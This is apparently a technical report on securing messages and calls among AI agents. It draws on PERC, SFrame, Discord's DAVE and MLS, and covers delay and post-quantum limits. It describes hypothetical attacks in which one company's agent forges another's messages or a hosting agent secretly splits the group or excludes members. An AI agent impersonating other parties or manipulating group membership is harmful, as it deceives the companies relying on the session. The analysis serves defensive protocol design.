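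A dishonest media distributor can still withhold audio or deliver it late. Because the distributor normally forwards only some of the speakers, listeners have to accept gaps in a stream and may not notice that what they hear is minutes or hours old. Changing the keys periodically limits the delay. In an agent session, the same kind of delay could make an old price look current unless the message itself had an expiry time.

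PERC also encrypts RTCP only hop by hop, so the media distributor can read and forge control reports. Jones and colleagues forbid phones from putting confidential information in them.

### How the keys reach everyone

Jennings, Mattsson and colleagues, in *Encrypted Key Transport for DTLS and Secure RTP*, define the method that PERC uses to share keys, Encrypted Key Transport (EKT). Suppose Alice joins a conference that Bob is already in:

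1. Alice's phone carries out a DTLS handshake with the key distributor. The messages pass through the media distributor, which does not learn the resulting keys.
2. The key distributor sends her phone the group key over this protected connection, with a salt, a number that identifies the key, and a lifetime in seconds. Bob's phone already has the same group key and salt.
3. Alice's phone picks a random master key and uses it to encrypt her audio.
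4. It encrypts this master key under the group key, together with her stream's source identifier and rollover counter, and attaches the result to the end of an audio packet.
5. Bob's phone finds the right group key by its number and decrypts the attachment. If the source identifier inside differs from the one on the packet, it discards the attachment.
6. Otherwise it stores Alice's master key under that identifier and decrypts her audio.

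The attachment includes the rollover counter because a phone that joins late can't determine how many times the sequence number has restarted. Alice's phone should attach the key to three packets in a row, in case some go missing. In an audio-only conference, it should then repeat the key every 100 milliseconds, which is every fifth packet at 50 packets a second, so that newcomers can start listening almost immediately. The other packets end with a single byte indicating that no key is attached.

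This takes one handshake per participant instead of one per pair, so a conference of 1,000 people needs 1,000 handshakes instead of 499,500. But as Jennings and colleagues acknowledge, the participants cannot directly authenticate one another. Bob's phone relies on the key distributor having admitted Alice and has never checked her certificate itself.

### Encrypting whole frames

*Secure Frame (SFrame)*, by Omara, Uberti and colleagues, keeps the two layers but makes the inner one independent of SRTP. A frame is one unit of encoded media, such as a single picture in a video, and a large frame fills several packets. SFrame can encrypt the frame before the sender splits it into packets, so a picture that fills ten packets needs one authentication tag instead of ten. An application can also apply SFrame to each packet separately, which is easier to fit into some existing software but uses more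 bandwidth.

Each encrypted frame begins with a short header that contains a key identifier and a counter. The receiver uses the identifier to find the sender's key. The counter does a similar job to SRTP's packet index and must never repeat under the same key. Omara and colleagues let the application decide whether to reject repeated frames.

SFrame doesn't include a way to agree on keys. Participants can send each other their keys over a channel that is already end-to-end encrypted, or derive them from MLS. This choice determines who can decrypt the call. If a conference company generated the keys on its own server, it could decrypt every frame.

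### How one member can pose as another

If the three agents in the delivery example protected their messages with EKT, the carrier's agent could invent a master key, encrypt it together with the supplier's source identifier under the group key, and attach the result to a packet with the same identifier. The buyer's software would find that the identifiers match and store the new key as the supplier's. It would then accept "the goods are ready" from the carrier as a message from the supplier. The carrier's agent could also use the supplier's real master key, which it already has so that it can read the supplier's messages.

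The engineers behind these standards acknowledge the problem. Jennings and colleagues write that "Group members can impersonate each other." Jones and colleagues say that a PERC endpoint can tell only that a packet's sender had received the group key. TESLA, an existing SRTP option, does identify the sender, who reveals each authentication key only after the packets have arrived. But in 2021 nobody had defined how to use it with PERC.

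SFrame has the same weakness because its keys are also symmetric. Omara and colleagues say that receivers can verify who sent a frame, even when the server uses one stream for several speakers. This holds only against the server, which has no inner keys and so cannot pass off Carol's frame as Bob's. Carol can still forge a frame in Bob's name, and they note that preventing this would require digital signatures.

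| Design | Who can read the call besides the participants | Can one participant pose as another? | Can the relay pose as a participant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate links to a server | The server | Not if the server checks each link | Yes |
| PERC with EKT | The key distributor, if it obtains the packets | Yes | Not without the group key |
| SFrame | Anyone else to whom the application gives the keys | Yes | Not without the senders' keys |

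In practice, Carol also has to get her forged packets past the relay. On the chat service Discord, the relay accepts packets marked as Bob's only if they decrypt with the key for Bob's own link. Carol doesn't have that key, so the relay drops her forgeries. A PERC media distributor could do much the same, although Jones and colleagues still list the use of another endpoint's identifier as a possible attack. With this check, neither Carol nor the relay can forge Bob's audio alone, but they can do it together. That may be good enough for a call among friends, but it is less reassuring for three companies if one of them has business ties to the relay's operator.

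People on a call may also notice impersonation themselves. If Carol talks under Bob's name, Alice hears Carol's voice, and Bob may hear people reply to something he never said. This defence has weakened. Listeners often accept cloned voices, and *VOICE-ZEUS* (2023) describes how an attacker could fake the security check in an encrypted Zoom meeting by rearranging recordings of a victim's spoken digits.

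Agents don't have even this much. "Ready for collection on Tuesday" is the same text whichever agent sends it. The buyer's agent might notice an unusual style or an unlikely price, but the carrier's agent has read the supplier's earlier messages and can imitate their style and prices, so the cryptography has to authenticate the sender.

### What conferencing products use

PERC does not seem to have caught on. According to the 2020 charter for the group that wrote SFrame, on the IETF's *Concluded WG Secure Media Frames (sframe)* page, PERC's close ties to SRTP had "prevented widespread deployment". That judgement was early, since the IETF didn't publish the PERC framework and EKT until January 2021. In 2024, Omara and colleagues again criticised PERC's double encryption as inefficient and complex. They had a reason to find fault because they were promoting a replacement, but one of them, Richard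 Barnes, had also co-written the double-encryption standard.

Since early March 2026, Discord has encrypted every voice and video call end to end by default, except in stage channels, which are for broadcasts to larger audiences. Its protocol, DAVE, already covered tens of millions of calls a day in 2025, according to Discord. Discord's *Meet DAVE* explains that the protocol encrypts whole frames, as SFrame can, and takes its keys from MLS. There is no key distributor, and the relay can't decrypt the audio. But every participant knows every sender's key, so only the relay's check on each link stops one participant from posing as another.

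Participants also rely on Discord to identify who is in the call. Its server compares the user ID in each participant's MLS credential with the logged-in account. To avoid depending on the server, participants can compare a 30-digit code over another channel, and a mismatch shows that they don't all have the same view of the group.

Discord acknowledges that while the keys are changing, a skilled attacker in the call can craft a single encrypted frame that different participants decrypt to different content. The security firm Trail of Bits rated this flaw low in severity and hard to exploit, but it could matter more to agents than to people. If agents used the same scheme, a supplier could try to send two companies different prices in what looked like one message.

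During the rollout, end-to-end encryption also required every participant to have a supported client. One unsupported client switched the whole call back to encryption that ended at Discord's server. Discord now refuses such clients, and third-party bots that join voice calls have had to support DAVE since 2 March 2026. Programs therefore already take part in these encrypted calls and hold the same keys as the people. Discord has no current plans to encrypt text end to end, because many of its features depend on the company being able to read messages. DAVE therefore does not protect agents that write to each other in a Discord channel, like those in *Agents of Chaos*.

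Zoom made basic end-to-end encryption available to customers in October 2020, according to Dodis, Jost and colleagues (2023), who carried out the first formal security analysis of its protocol.

### Who could run a key distributor for three agents

PERC needs someone to run the key distributor, but the buyer, supplier and carrier have no obvious candidate. Jones and colleagues allow a participant to do it. If the buyer ran it, no additional company could read the messages, since the buyer's agent already reads them all. But the buyer would control who joined, so it could secretly let in a rival carrier, or shut out the real carrier and use its own software to impersonate it. The supplier's agent might never notice, because under EKT it authenticates the key distributor, not the other agents.

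The relay's operator could run the key distributor instead. It would then have both the packets and the group key, so the conference would be no more private than one on an ordinary conference server.

If a fourth company, perhaps an auditor or a trade association, held the keys and the relay carried the messages, neither could read the messages alone. The three principals would still have to trust the two operators not to cooperate, and trust the fourth company to delete old keys, which their agents could not check. Someone would also have to tell the fourth company which agents to admit, a question Jones and colleagues leave outside their framework.

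With only three agents, a key distributor doesn't save any handshakes, because three are needed whether each agent connects to the distributor or every pair connects directly. Direct links also identify the sender of each message, and no outside company holds a key. However, each agent has to send its group messages twice, and the supplier could promise Tuesday to the buyer and Wednesday to the carrier. A shared key becomes the better option as the group grows.

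MLS lets a larger group agree on a shared key without a key distributor, but the members still need a reliable way to learn which agent belongs to which company. MLS signs the messages it carries, so agents that send their text inside it can tell who wrote what. Discord's audio lacks these signatures because its DAVE protocol takes only the keys from MLS and encrypts the frames separately.

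## Adding and removing agents during a session

Suppose the buyer, the supplier and the carrier are arranging their delivery when the buyer decides to insure the goods. An insurer's agent has to join the session, see the relevant details and quote a price. It then has no reason to stay, and the three companies would prefer that it not read anything sent before it joined or after it left.

The group can achieve this by changing its shared key whenever an agent joins or leaves, provided somebody can get the new key to all current members and nobody else. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2023) standardises a way to distribute keys in groups of two to several thousand members. It divides the life of a group into epochs, each with a fixed membership and its own secrets. A message called a Commit ends one epoch and begins the next.

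### How a fourth agent joins

1. The insurer's agent publishes a KeyPackage, a signed file with its credential, the public key for checking its signatures, and public keys that others can use to encrypt to it.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the KeyPackage and checks its signature, credential and expiry date.
3. The buyer's agent signs a Commit that adds the insurer, and sends it to the supplier and the carrier.
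4. It also prepares a Welcome, a message encrypted so that only the insurer's agent can open it. The Welcome contains a secret for computing the new epoch's keys and a description of the group. The buyer's agent holds it back until the group has accepted the Commit.
5. The supplier's and carrier's agents check the buyer's signature and the insurer's credential, then compute the new keys.
6. The insurer's agent opens the Welcome, checks the credentials of all the members and computes the same keys.

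Each Commit includes an authentication tag made with a key from the new epoch. An agent with a different member list computes different keys, so the tag doesn't match. This means nobody can secretly add a rival carrier, which a PERC key distributor could do. The supplier's software has to process the Commit that adds the rival, or it can no longer read the group's messages.

The insurer's agent cannot derive earlier keys from the secret in the Welcome, so it joins without knowing what the others have said. Somebody has to repeat the value of the goods and the address, which gives an AI agent a chance to send only what the newcomer needs.

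### How the group shuts an agent out

MLS arranges the members' keys in a tree. With four agents it looks like this:

```
              root
            /      \
         left      right
        /    \     /    \
    buyer supplier carrier insurer
```

Every position in the tree can hold a key pair. Each private key at the bottom belongs to one agent, and only the agents below a higher position know its private key. If the position labeled "right" has a key pair, the buyer can encrypt a secret to it once, and both the carrier and the insurer can read it.

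When the insurer's work is finished, the buyer's agent removes it:

1. It deletes the insurer's key and every key above it, which here means "right" and "root".
2. It makes a new key pair for itself and picks a random secret for "left". From this it computes a secret for "root", using a function that nobody can reverse.
3. It encrypts the "left" secret with the supplier's public key. It encrypts the "root" secret with the carrier's own public key, since "right" is now empty.
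4. It puts the new public keys and both encrypted secrets into a Commit.

The supplier's agent decrypts the first secret and computes the second from it, and the carrier's agent decrypts the second directly. The insurer's agent can decrypt neither, even if it sees the whole Commit. Each remaining agent then computes the secret for the new epoch, in simplified form:

new epoch secret = KDF(secret from the previous epoch, new secret from the root, description of the group)

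A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that turns secrets into keys. The insurer's agent knows the first input and may know the third, but it can't compute the result without the second.

The protection begins for each sender only when that sender processes the Commit. If a relay withholds the supplier's copy, the supplier's agent keeps encrypting with the old keys, which the insurer's agent still has. A relay working with the insurer could pass those messages to the insurer.

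An agent cannot remove itself by sending a Commit, because the sender chooses the new secrets and would still know them. It has to propose its own removal and wait for another member to send the Commit.

### What the tree saves

| | 8 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links between every pair | 28 | 499,500 |
| Encryptions needed to send a new key to each other member separately | 7 | 999 |
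| Levels in the tree above the members | 3 | 10 |

A session with n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The tree doubles in width at each level, so 3 levels are enough for 8 agents and 10 are enough for 1,024. If every position in the tree holds a key, an agent that changes its own keys needs at most one encryption per level.

The second row is the fairer comparison with the tree, because agents set up direct links only once and need no new keys when one of them is removed. The others stop sending to the removed agent, but they still have to encrypt each message separately for every remaining agent.

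A Commit takes more than one encryption per level when the tree has gaps. Removing an agent creates gaps because it deletes the keys above that agent. In a full tree of eight, a removal takes between two and four encryptions, depending on the positions of the agent making the removal and the agent being removed. New members do not immediately receive all the private keys above them, and until they do, a Commit may also need an extra encryption for each new member.

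A new group's tree has the most gaps. If one agent has just added 999 others, the only shared keys are those directly above it in the tree, so its next key change takes 999 encryptions, as many as without a tree. The gaps fill as other members send their own Commits. Barnes and colleagues also require each newcomer to obtain and check the public part of the whole tree. For the last agent to join a group of 1,000, that means about 2,000 positions, including 1,000 members' credentials. The time these steps take depends on the software and the network.

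### Stolen keys

Forward secrecy means that someone who steals an agent's current keys cannot use them to decrypt older messages. For example, an attacker who copies the carrier's keys on Friday cannot use them to read a recording of Tuesday's messages. MLS provides forward secrecy by giving each message its own key and requiring agents to delete keys after use.

This works only if every member has deleted Tuesday's keys. An agent that has been offline since Monday still needs them to catch up, so an attacker could steal them from that agent. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) also warns that applications often keep the decrypted messages. These saved messages are probably the larger problem for AI agents, because many agents store their conversations as memory, and an attacker who can read that memory doesn't need the keys.

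MLS also lets a group recover after a key theft, a property known as post-compromise security. Once the carrier has removed the intruder from its machine, its agent sends a Commit with new keys, and the stolen keys become useless as soon as the other members process the Commit. The agent could instead send an Update, a proposal to replace its key, but this takes effect only after another member includes it in a Commit. Because a theft may go unnoticed, Barnes and colleagues advise members to change their keys regularly, usually every few hours or days.

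Recovery is harder if the intruder is still active, because it can send new keys in the carrier's name. The other members then have to remove the carrier's agent. If the intruder has copied the carrier's signature key, the carrier also has to replace its credential. MLS permits that, but in Chapman's proposal the signature key is also the agent's name. The carrier's agent would therefore have to return under a new name and persuade the others that it was the same agent.

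### The signature on each message

MLS prevents the impersonation that a shared key alone would allow, because each sender signs its messages. The signature also covers the group and the epoch, so nobody can reuse a message in another session or after the next Commit. The signature does not cover the message's counter, so a dishonest member can still replay another member's message during the same epoch by re-encrypting it with a new counter.

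### Who may send a Commit

In MLS, any member can add or remove others. Beurdouche and colleagues leave restrictions to each application but warn that all members must apply the same rules. If the supplier's software accepts a Commit that the carrier's rejects, the two end up in different epochs and cannot read each other's messages.

The same thing can happen without any disagreement about rules. The buyer might add an insurer at the same moment as the supplier adds a warehouse. Both Commits start from the same epoch, and the group can accept only one. A server can put the Commits in order, or the agents can choose between them by a fixed rule. The member whose Commit is rejected has to try again, and in a busy group a member might never get its Commit accepted.

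Putting one participant in charge of membership avoids most of these conflicts, and two proposals for agents do this.

### SLIM's moderator

SLIM, the Cisco engineers' messaging network, runs a software "session layer" alongside each agent. This layer tracks the group, acknowledges messages and, if the operator wants it, handles MLS. A separate management system can configure the relays, but it does not carry messages.

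Muscariello and colleagues give each group a moderator, which invites and removes members and may be one of the agents or a dedicated channel manager. Each group has one channel for data and another for control messages, and the names of both depend partly on the moderator's identity. To ask five carriers for a price, the buyer's agent can list their names and make one request. SLIM then creates a group with the buyer's agent as moderator, invites the carriers and labels each answer with the carrier that sent it.

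Adding and removing agents during a session is convenient, but the effect of a removal depends on whether the session uses MLS, which is optional. With MLS on, a removed agent must not be able to decrypt later messages. Without it, the group has no keys to change, so a removal presumably works only if the relays stop delivering messages to the removed agent. Identity binding is also optional, and without it the moderator might invite an agent that is using another company's name.

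Agents may also go offline without losing their place in the group. They send regular signals to show they are running, and an agent that returns can rejoin and update its keys if it has missed an epoch. Muscariello and colleagues don't describe the steps of that update. This suits agents that stop when they have no work, but it conflicts somewhat with MLS's advice to evict members that stay offline too long, because their old keys put past messages at risk. The November draft gives no measurements of how long agents take to join, leave or return.

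### Chapman's designated committer

Chapman lets a group choose one member as its "designated committer", the only agent allowed to send Commits. In Atom, the implementation of the draft, this is the agent that hosts the room. The draft also allows other ways to share the right to commit.

To add the insurer, the host sends the Commit to every existing member and the Welcome to the insurer. Chapman added the requirement to send the Commit to existing members in the August revision, to fix a failure that appears only with three or more agents. A host adding a second agent has nobody else to inform, but if it adds a third by sending only the Welcome, the newcomer joins and the second agent stays in the old epoch. Atom has since passed a test with three agents that included a restart, all on one machine.

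Having a sole committer also affects how many encryptions each key change needs. The tree's gaps fill up only when members in different parts of it send Commits. If only the host sends them, a host with 999 other members would need 999 encryptions every time it changed its keys, however long the group had existed. With three agents, the host needs two encryptions whether or not the others send Commits, so the tests so far would not have shown this difference.

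The other members also depend on the host to recover from key theft. They can propose new keys for themselves, but the keys don't take effect until the host commits the proposal, so nobody can shut out an intruder while the host's agent is inactive.

### How a group can break

| Failure | What the agents notice | Stated remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A Commit reaches only some members | The others cannot decrypt new messages | In Chapman's draft, close the session and start again |
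| A member forges a Commit in the host's name | An agent joins or leaves without the host's decision | Check who signed the Commit |
| Somebody uses up an agent's KeyPackages | Nobody can add that agent to a new group | Limit how fast anyone can download them |
| An agent restores only part of its saved state | The software cannot load the state, or later messages fail | Discard the state and join again |
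| The list of members disagrees with the tree | An agent that seems to have left can still read messages | Trust the tree; no repair for the mismatch |

The first failure is likely to be accidental. The host moves to the new epoch and sends the Commit to each member separately, so a crash or lost connection halfway through leaves some members in the old epoch. Chapman specifies no way to bring them up to date. Restarting the session is safe, and it takes little work with three agents, but a group of hundreds would have to rebuild the session after one failed delivery.

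MLS has a gentler option that lets an agent that has fallen behind add itself back using a published description of the group. Beurdouche and colleagues warn that doing this automatically can be dangerous. A dishonest relay could send the agent an invalid Commit to make it rejoin, then supply an old description that still includes a compromised member, so that an intruder could read the group's messages.

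Only a member, or someone with a member's keys, can forge a Commit, because an outsider cannot produce a valid signature and tag. But in MLS any member's Commit is valid, so the carrier's agent could sign one and put the host's name on the outside of the message. Software that checks only that name would accept it. Chapman requires agents to check the name on the outside and recommends that they also check who signed the Commit. The second check stops this attack and should arguably be compulsory, but Chapman lists only the first, weaker check among Atom's features.

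KeyPackages run out because each is meant for a single use. When they do, existing sessions continue, so an operator may not notice for some time that new customers cannot reach its agent. Besides suggesting limits on downloads, Barnes and colleagues allow an agent to publish one reusable "last resort" KeyPackage, which keeps the agent reachable but creates some exposure to replay attacks.

An agent that restarts often risks restoring only part of its state. If it forgets which message keys it has used, it might use one twice, the mistake that exposed the VENONA messages. MLS reduces this danger by mixing four random bytes into the encryption of each message, but Chapman still forbids an agent to continue with incomplete state. An MLS agent that has lost its state can rejoin as a new member and remove its old entry, but it doesn't get back the messages it missed.

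An application usually keeps its own list of who is in a room, and the last failure is that this list can show an agent as having left while its keys are still in the tree. This failure has the least satisfactory answer, since Chapman tells operators to rely on the tree to determine who can decrypt but leaves the mismatch itself for later work. In one example in the draft, a host leaves without a Commit to remove it. The host cannot remove itself, and the designated-committer rule prevents anyone else from doing so. The remaining agents would have to form a new group to be sure that the old host could no longer read their messages.

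### If the host is dishonest

Neither proposal discusses a dishonest moderator or committer, but the rules of MLS show roughly what one could do. If the buyer hosts the session and wants an advantage over the others, its agent can refuse to admit the supplier's preferred insurer, remove the carrier during a negotiation, or ignore the supplier's request to replace a stolen key. It can also read everything, as every member can, and copy it to outsiders without adding them to the group.

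A host can also damage the group by sending a malformed Commit, in which the host encrypts the correct secret for one branch of the tree and a wrong one for another. Some agents then accept the Commit and others reject it. Barnes and colleagues suggest that applications wait until one agent in each affected branch has confirmed the Commit. MLS has no built-in message for this confirmation.

A subtler trick is to send different Commits to different members. The buyer's agent could send the supplier a Commit that removes the carrier, and send the carrier one that removes the supplier. It would then be in two separate groups and could tell each company that the other had withdrawn, and each would see a correctly signed change. MLS gives every epoch an epoch authenticator, a value that members can compare to check whether they are in the same group. The supplier and the carrier would discover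 the split if they compared it over a channel that the buyer didn't control. Between them, their agents would also have two Commits for the same epoch, both signed by the buyer, which would be strong evidence against the buyer.

Even a dishonest host cannot sign messages as the supplier, and if it adds a rival carrier to the group, the rival appears in every other member's key tree. The supplier's agent may have no right to remove the rival, but it can stop sending prices. In SLIM, this protection exists only if the operator has turned on MLS. Otherwise the supplier's agent has no key tree to check and has to trust the moderator's account of who is listening.

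## Meeting limits on delay and message size

Every signature, handshake and key change takes time and adds data to a session. People on a phone call notice delays of a fraction of a second, so the designers of SRTP had to keep the added time and data very small. Agents that exchange text can wait much longer but must not lose a message. Agents that speak on live calls need both short delays and reliable delivery.

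### How much delay a conversation allows

Engineers usually take their limits on delay from Recommendation G.114, *One-way transmission time* (2003), published by ITU-T, the standards branch of the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Its limit for network planning is 400 milliseconds in one direction. The 150 milliseconds often quoted as its maximum is the level below which most applications feel essentially immediate, although some highly interactive tasks may suffer even below 100.

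If 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre connect Alice and Bob, ITU-T's planning figure of 5 microseconds per kilometre gives a delay of 50 milliseconds. A codec that handles speech in 20-millisecond pieces adds 40 to 60 milliseconds, because the phone has to collect each piece before it can process and send it. That leaves 40 to 60 of the 150 milliseconds for everything else, including the time Bob's phone holds packets in a buffer to even out their arrival. On a call through a high-orbit satellite, the trip through space alone takes 260 milliseconds.

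### Why SRTP does not wait for lost packets

If a packet goes missing on this call, Bob's phone could request another copy, but getting it would take at least 100 milliseconds. The sound would probably arrive too late to play, so the phone continues without it. SRTP therefore lets the receiver decrypt each packet separately and in any order, so that losing one packet doesn't stop it from decrypting later ones.

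In an early draft of the SRTP standard, Baugher (2002) listed as goals high tolerance to packet loss and reordering, little computation, low memory use and limited growth in packet size. Another goal was to keep a damaged bit from corrupting the rest of the packet. SRTP's bit-by-bit encryption achieves this, but a receiver that checks the authentication tag discards the whole damaged packet.

SRTP can also change its session keys after a set number of packets. According to *Secure RTP Frequently Asked Questions*, the receiver uses each packet's index to determine when to switch keys, so the two phones stay in sync despite missing packets as long as their rollover counters match.

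SRTP can add as little as a 10-byte tag to each packet because the phones exchange certificates and signatures once, during the handshake, and then use a shared key.

### Messages that must arrive

Losing a message between agents can matter more than losing a packet of speech, which causes a click, because the message may be an instruction to cancel an order. In *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, Sarker, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ask for different types of traffic to be treated differently. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, dated 19 July 2026 and due to expire on 20 January 2027.

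| Traffic between agents | Delivery it needs |
|---|---|
| Control messages, authorisation checks and structured results | Complete and in order |
| Live audio, video and frequent sensor readings | Fast, with some loss allowed |
| Large files and model inputs | Complete, at high speed |

Keeping large files separate from urgent messages, such as cancellations, also helps limit delay. On a single TCP connection, the usual basis for web traffic, a receiver cannot read later data until any missing data arrives, so a lost fragment of a large file could hold up a cancellation. QUIC, a newer transport protocol, divides a connection into streams, and a loss delays only the stream it belongs to.

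Agent sessions can also last for days, with some members offline at times. The carrier's agent might confirm a collection on Friday, lose its connection and return on Monday. TLS and QUIC can help it reconnect, but they do not record whether the supplier received the confirmation or what the agents still have to do. Sarker and colleagues therefore want each session to have a lasting identifier, a single-use token for rejoining, an acknowledgement of the last message received, and a check that nobody has altered the saved context.

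They would also make it safe to send a cancellation twice. The receiving agent would have to report whether it had stopped the work, had already finished it or could not fully undo it. The draft mostly sets requirements without saying how to meet them, and its section on new protocol work still reads "TBD".

### How long agents took, and how much of it was security

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) compares the time agents spent on a task with the time their security checks took. MAGIQ lets people set which other agents their agent may contact, how many messages it may send and for how long. It enforces these limits with cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The paper compares the system with SAGA, an earlier system of the same type that uses conventional cryptography.

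The agents worked on three kinds of task, involving calendars, email and writing. For the timings, Avizheh and colleagues assumed that one agent was in Europe and any others were in Asia, with the central server that manages contacts on the US west coast. They took the network delays from published measurements. With GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.5, the results were:

| Time per task | Two agents | Three agents |
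|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 7.3–30.5 seconds | 23.5–66.7 seconds |
| Sending messages | 0.66–1.14 seconds | 1.22–2.19 seconds |
| MAGIQ's checks | 0.176 seconds | 0.336 seconds |

The three-agent column leaves out one model time, 10.4 seconds, because it is probably a copying error. It is identical to the two-agent time for the same task and model, while every other time at least doubled.

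The model times cover whole tasks. The network times rise in steps of about 0.24 seconds, which suggests that the agents exchanged only a few messages per task and that each reply took a few seconds. A delay of a few seconds before each reply would disrupt a phone call, but it hardly matters to two companies arranging a delivery.

With two agents, the security checks added between 0.6% and 2.4% to the model time. Avizheh and colleagues report an overhead of "well under 2%" of total time, but in their fastest case it was slightly over 2%. SAGA's checks took 0.165 seconds, so the quantum-resistant cryptography added about a hundredth of a second.

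One round trip from Europe to the central server took most of MAGIQ's 0.176 seconds. The cryptography took about 0.02 seconds, so moving the server closer would save more time than buying a faster computer. The agents repeat this step once per session, which in the test allowed up to ten requests. After that, MAGIQ's processing takes 0.03 milliseconds per message at each end.

Messages are so cheap because MAGIQ counts them with a hash chain instead of a new public-key signature each time:

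1. The agent starts with a secret value and hashes it repeatedly, once for each message it may send.
2. Its owner signs the final value, which the other agent receives at the start.
3. With each message, the agent reveals the value one step further back in the chain.
4. The receiver hashes that value once and checks that the result matches the one it already has.

Nobody can reverse a hash, so only someone with the earlier values can continue the chain. The agent loses permission to send messages when the values run out.

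MAGIQ and DTLS-SRTP therefore both do their slowest work at the start and keep the overhead of each later message low. An agent protocol can still add long delays. AgentDID's blockchain checks took about 13.5 seconds, longer than the model took on several of these tasks. Security will also take up a larger share of the time as models get faster. If the model needed one second for a task, MAGIQ's 0.176 seconds would add nearly 18%.

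### Agents that speak on calls

ITU-T's guidance covers the time speech takes to reach the listener. An agent on a call also needs time to compose its answer, and several seconds of silence might make a customer hang up. MAGIQ's timings come from text agents, so they do not measure how quickly a voice agent replies.

Three individual Internet-Drafts deal with agents and live audio:

| Draft | Date | Audio | Agents' other messages |
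|---|---|---|---|
| MCP in SIP | September 2025; expired 2 April 2026 | SRTP | A separate channel over TLS |
| AGTP Communication Protocol | May 2026; stated expiry 19 November 2026 | TLS 1.3 or QUIC | The same protection as the audio |
| AI-Session-ID in SIP | February 2026 | Not its subject | Proposes an identifier to link them to a call |

*SIP Extension for Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (McCarthy-Howe, 2025) proposes two channels in one SIP call. SRTP carries the audio, and the Message Session Relay Protocol (MSRP) carries the agents' messages reliably and in order. In one example, a voice agent talks to a customer while sending a running transcript to a second agent, which looks up the customer's records. The messages can include audio timestamps, so the second agent can match them to moments in the call. If the customer interrupts, the voice agent can stop speaking without waiting for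 the lookup.

This division suits the two kinds of traffic because audio is still usable when some packets are lost, while a request to change a customer's record must arrive complete. But TLS protects each link separately, so an MSRP relay could read the agents' messages even if it could not decrypt the audio.

The case for putting MCP on SIP is weaker. McCarthy-Howe states that MCP over the web adds 300 to 800 milliseconds and that SIP would bring signalling below 100 milliseconds, but cites no source or test for either figure. The draft recommends web-based remote procedure calls for most uses and says the extension is not for general use on the internet. It also argues that SIP's sessions suit MCP's, but MCP removed its sessions in July 2026.

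The proposed Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is built specifically for agents. *AGTP Communication Protocol* (Hood, 2026) adds audio and video between two agents but leaves larger groups for later. It gives 150 milliseconds as the typical delay limit for natural conversation, which is stricter than ITU-T's advice. The draft uses RTP's timestamps and sequence numbers but leaves open whether to reuse the whole RTP format.

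Two of Hood's choices could make that target harder to meet. TLS 1.3 normally runs over TCP, where one lost packet delays the audio behind it. Each frame would also carry information about the agent's identity, and even a 32-byte identifier would make a protected G.711 packet about 18% larger. SRTP avoids these extra bytes because the handshake has already tied the keys to an identity.

The third draft deals with calls that move between systems. SIP's existing identifiers may change when someone transfers a call, so an AI service can lose track of which conversation the call belongs to. In March, Serafini (2026) asked the IETF's SIP group whether a lasting identifier would help, in *Request for comments on draft-nser-sip-ai-problem-statement-00*. Such an identifier would let a service find the earlier context but would not prove who was asking for it. A service that gave the context to anyone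 with the right identifier would repeat the weakness that A2ABreak found in A2A.

None of these drafts sends agents' text messages over SRTP or reports a test of doing so. The MAGIQ experiments did not use SRTP either, so they don't show how it would perform with such messages. Adding retransmission would be one way to make SRTP reliable, but McCarthy-Howe uses another channel.

### Larger signatures

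A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most handshakes use today, including RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves. NIST's draft plan was to discourage these methods from 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to Avizheh and colleagues. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, in October.

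The replacements are much bigger. A signature made with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve method, takes 64 bytes. For ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, Budzyn and colleagues give 2,420 to 4,627 bytes depending on the security level, which is 38 to 72 times as much.

SRTP packets would stay the same size, because their tags come from a shared key and contain no signature. If every packet carried the smallest ML-DSA signature, the signatures alone would take 968 kilobits a second, compared with 72.8 for an entire G.711 call with ordinary tags. However, an attacker who had recorded both the call and its handshake could break the key exchange years later, compute the SRTP keys and listen to the call.

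Handshakes become longer because they contain several signatures and public keys. Three of the largest ML-DSA signatures total 13.9 kilobytes, and a TCP sender can usually transmit only about 14 kilobytes before it must wait for an acknowledgement. Adding the public keys would exceed that limit and could require another round trip. Budzyn and colleagues point out that the problem is transmission, since computers can check an ML-DSA signature faster than an ECDSA one.

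Agents that sign every message would incur this overhead throughout the session. Adding 2,420 bytes to a text message does little harm, but if each agent in a long chain added a signature, the resulting file would be large.

### KEMTLS and the size of a MAGIQ session

Budzyn and colleagues propose shortening the handshake with KEMTLS, a variant of TLS that replaces the handshake signature with a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM). The buyer's agent uses the carrier's public key to encrypt a random secret. Only the carrier's private key can decrypt it, so the carrier proves its identity by computing the right session keys.

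The carrier's certificate still contains its issuer's large signature. Another version, KEMTLS-PDK, avoids sending the certificate by giving the buyer's agent the carrier's public key in advance. Budzyn and colleagues would publish that key in the carrier agent's DID document, recorded on a blockchain. The two agents could then authenticate each other within the first round trip.

They have not measured any of this. They describe their study as "primarily theoretical" and leave tests of KEMTLS-PDK's delay to later work. The buyer's agent also has to check on the blockchain that the carrier has not replaced or cancelled its key, and how long that would take is an open question. If it took seconds, as it did in AgentDID, it would add far more time than the shorter handshake saved.

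MAGIQ does have measurements of size:

| Data sent | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent, once | 10.40 KB | 27.28 KB |
| Setting up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Each request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |

A session of ten requests therefore takes about 94 kilobytes with MAGIQ and 8 with SAGA. MAGIQ's set-up uses about as much data as ten seconds of G.711 speech in one direction, mostly for post-quantum certificates and signatures. Nobody would notice this on an office connection, and agents that kept a session open would rarely have to repeat the set-up. But a buyer that asked five carriers for a price would have to send and receive about 443 kilobytes before making its first request.

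Registration also takes the user's computer about 36 seconds, because MAGIQ prepares a large set of signing keys in advance. Its signature scheme, XMSS, may use each key only once, so the software has to record which ones it has used. An agent restored from an old backup could reuse a key, much as an MLS agent with incomplete state could reuse a message key.

### The announcements of December 2026

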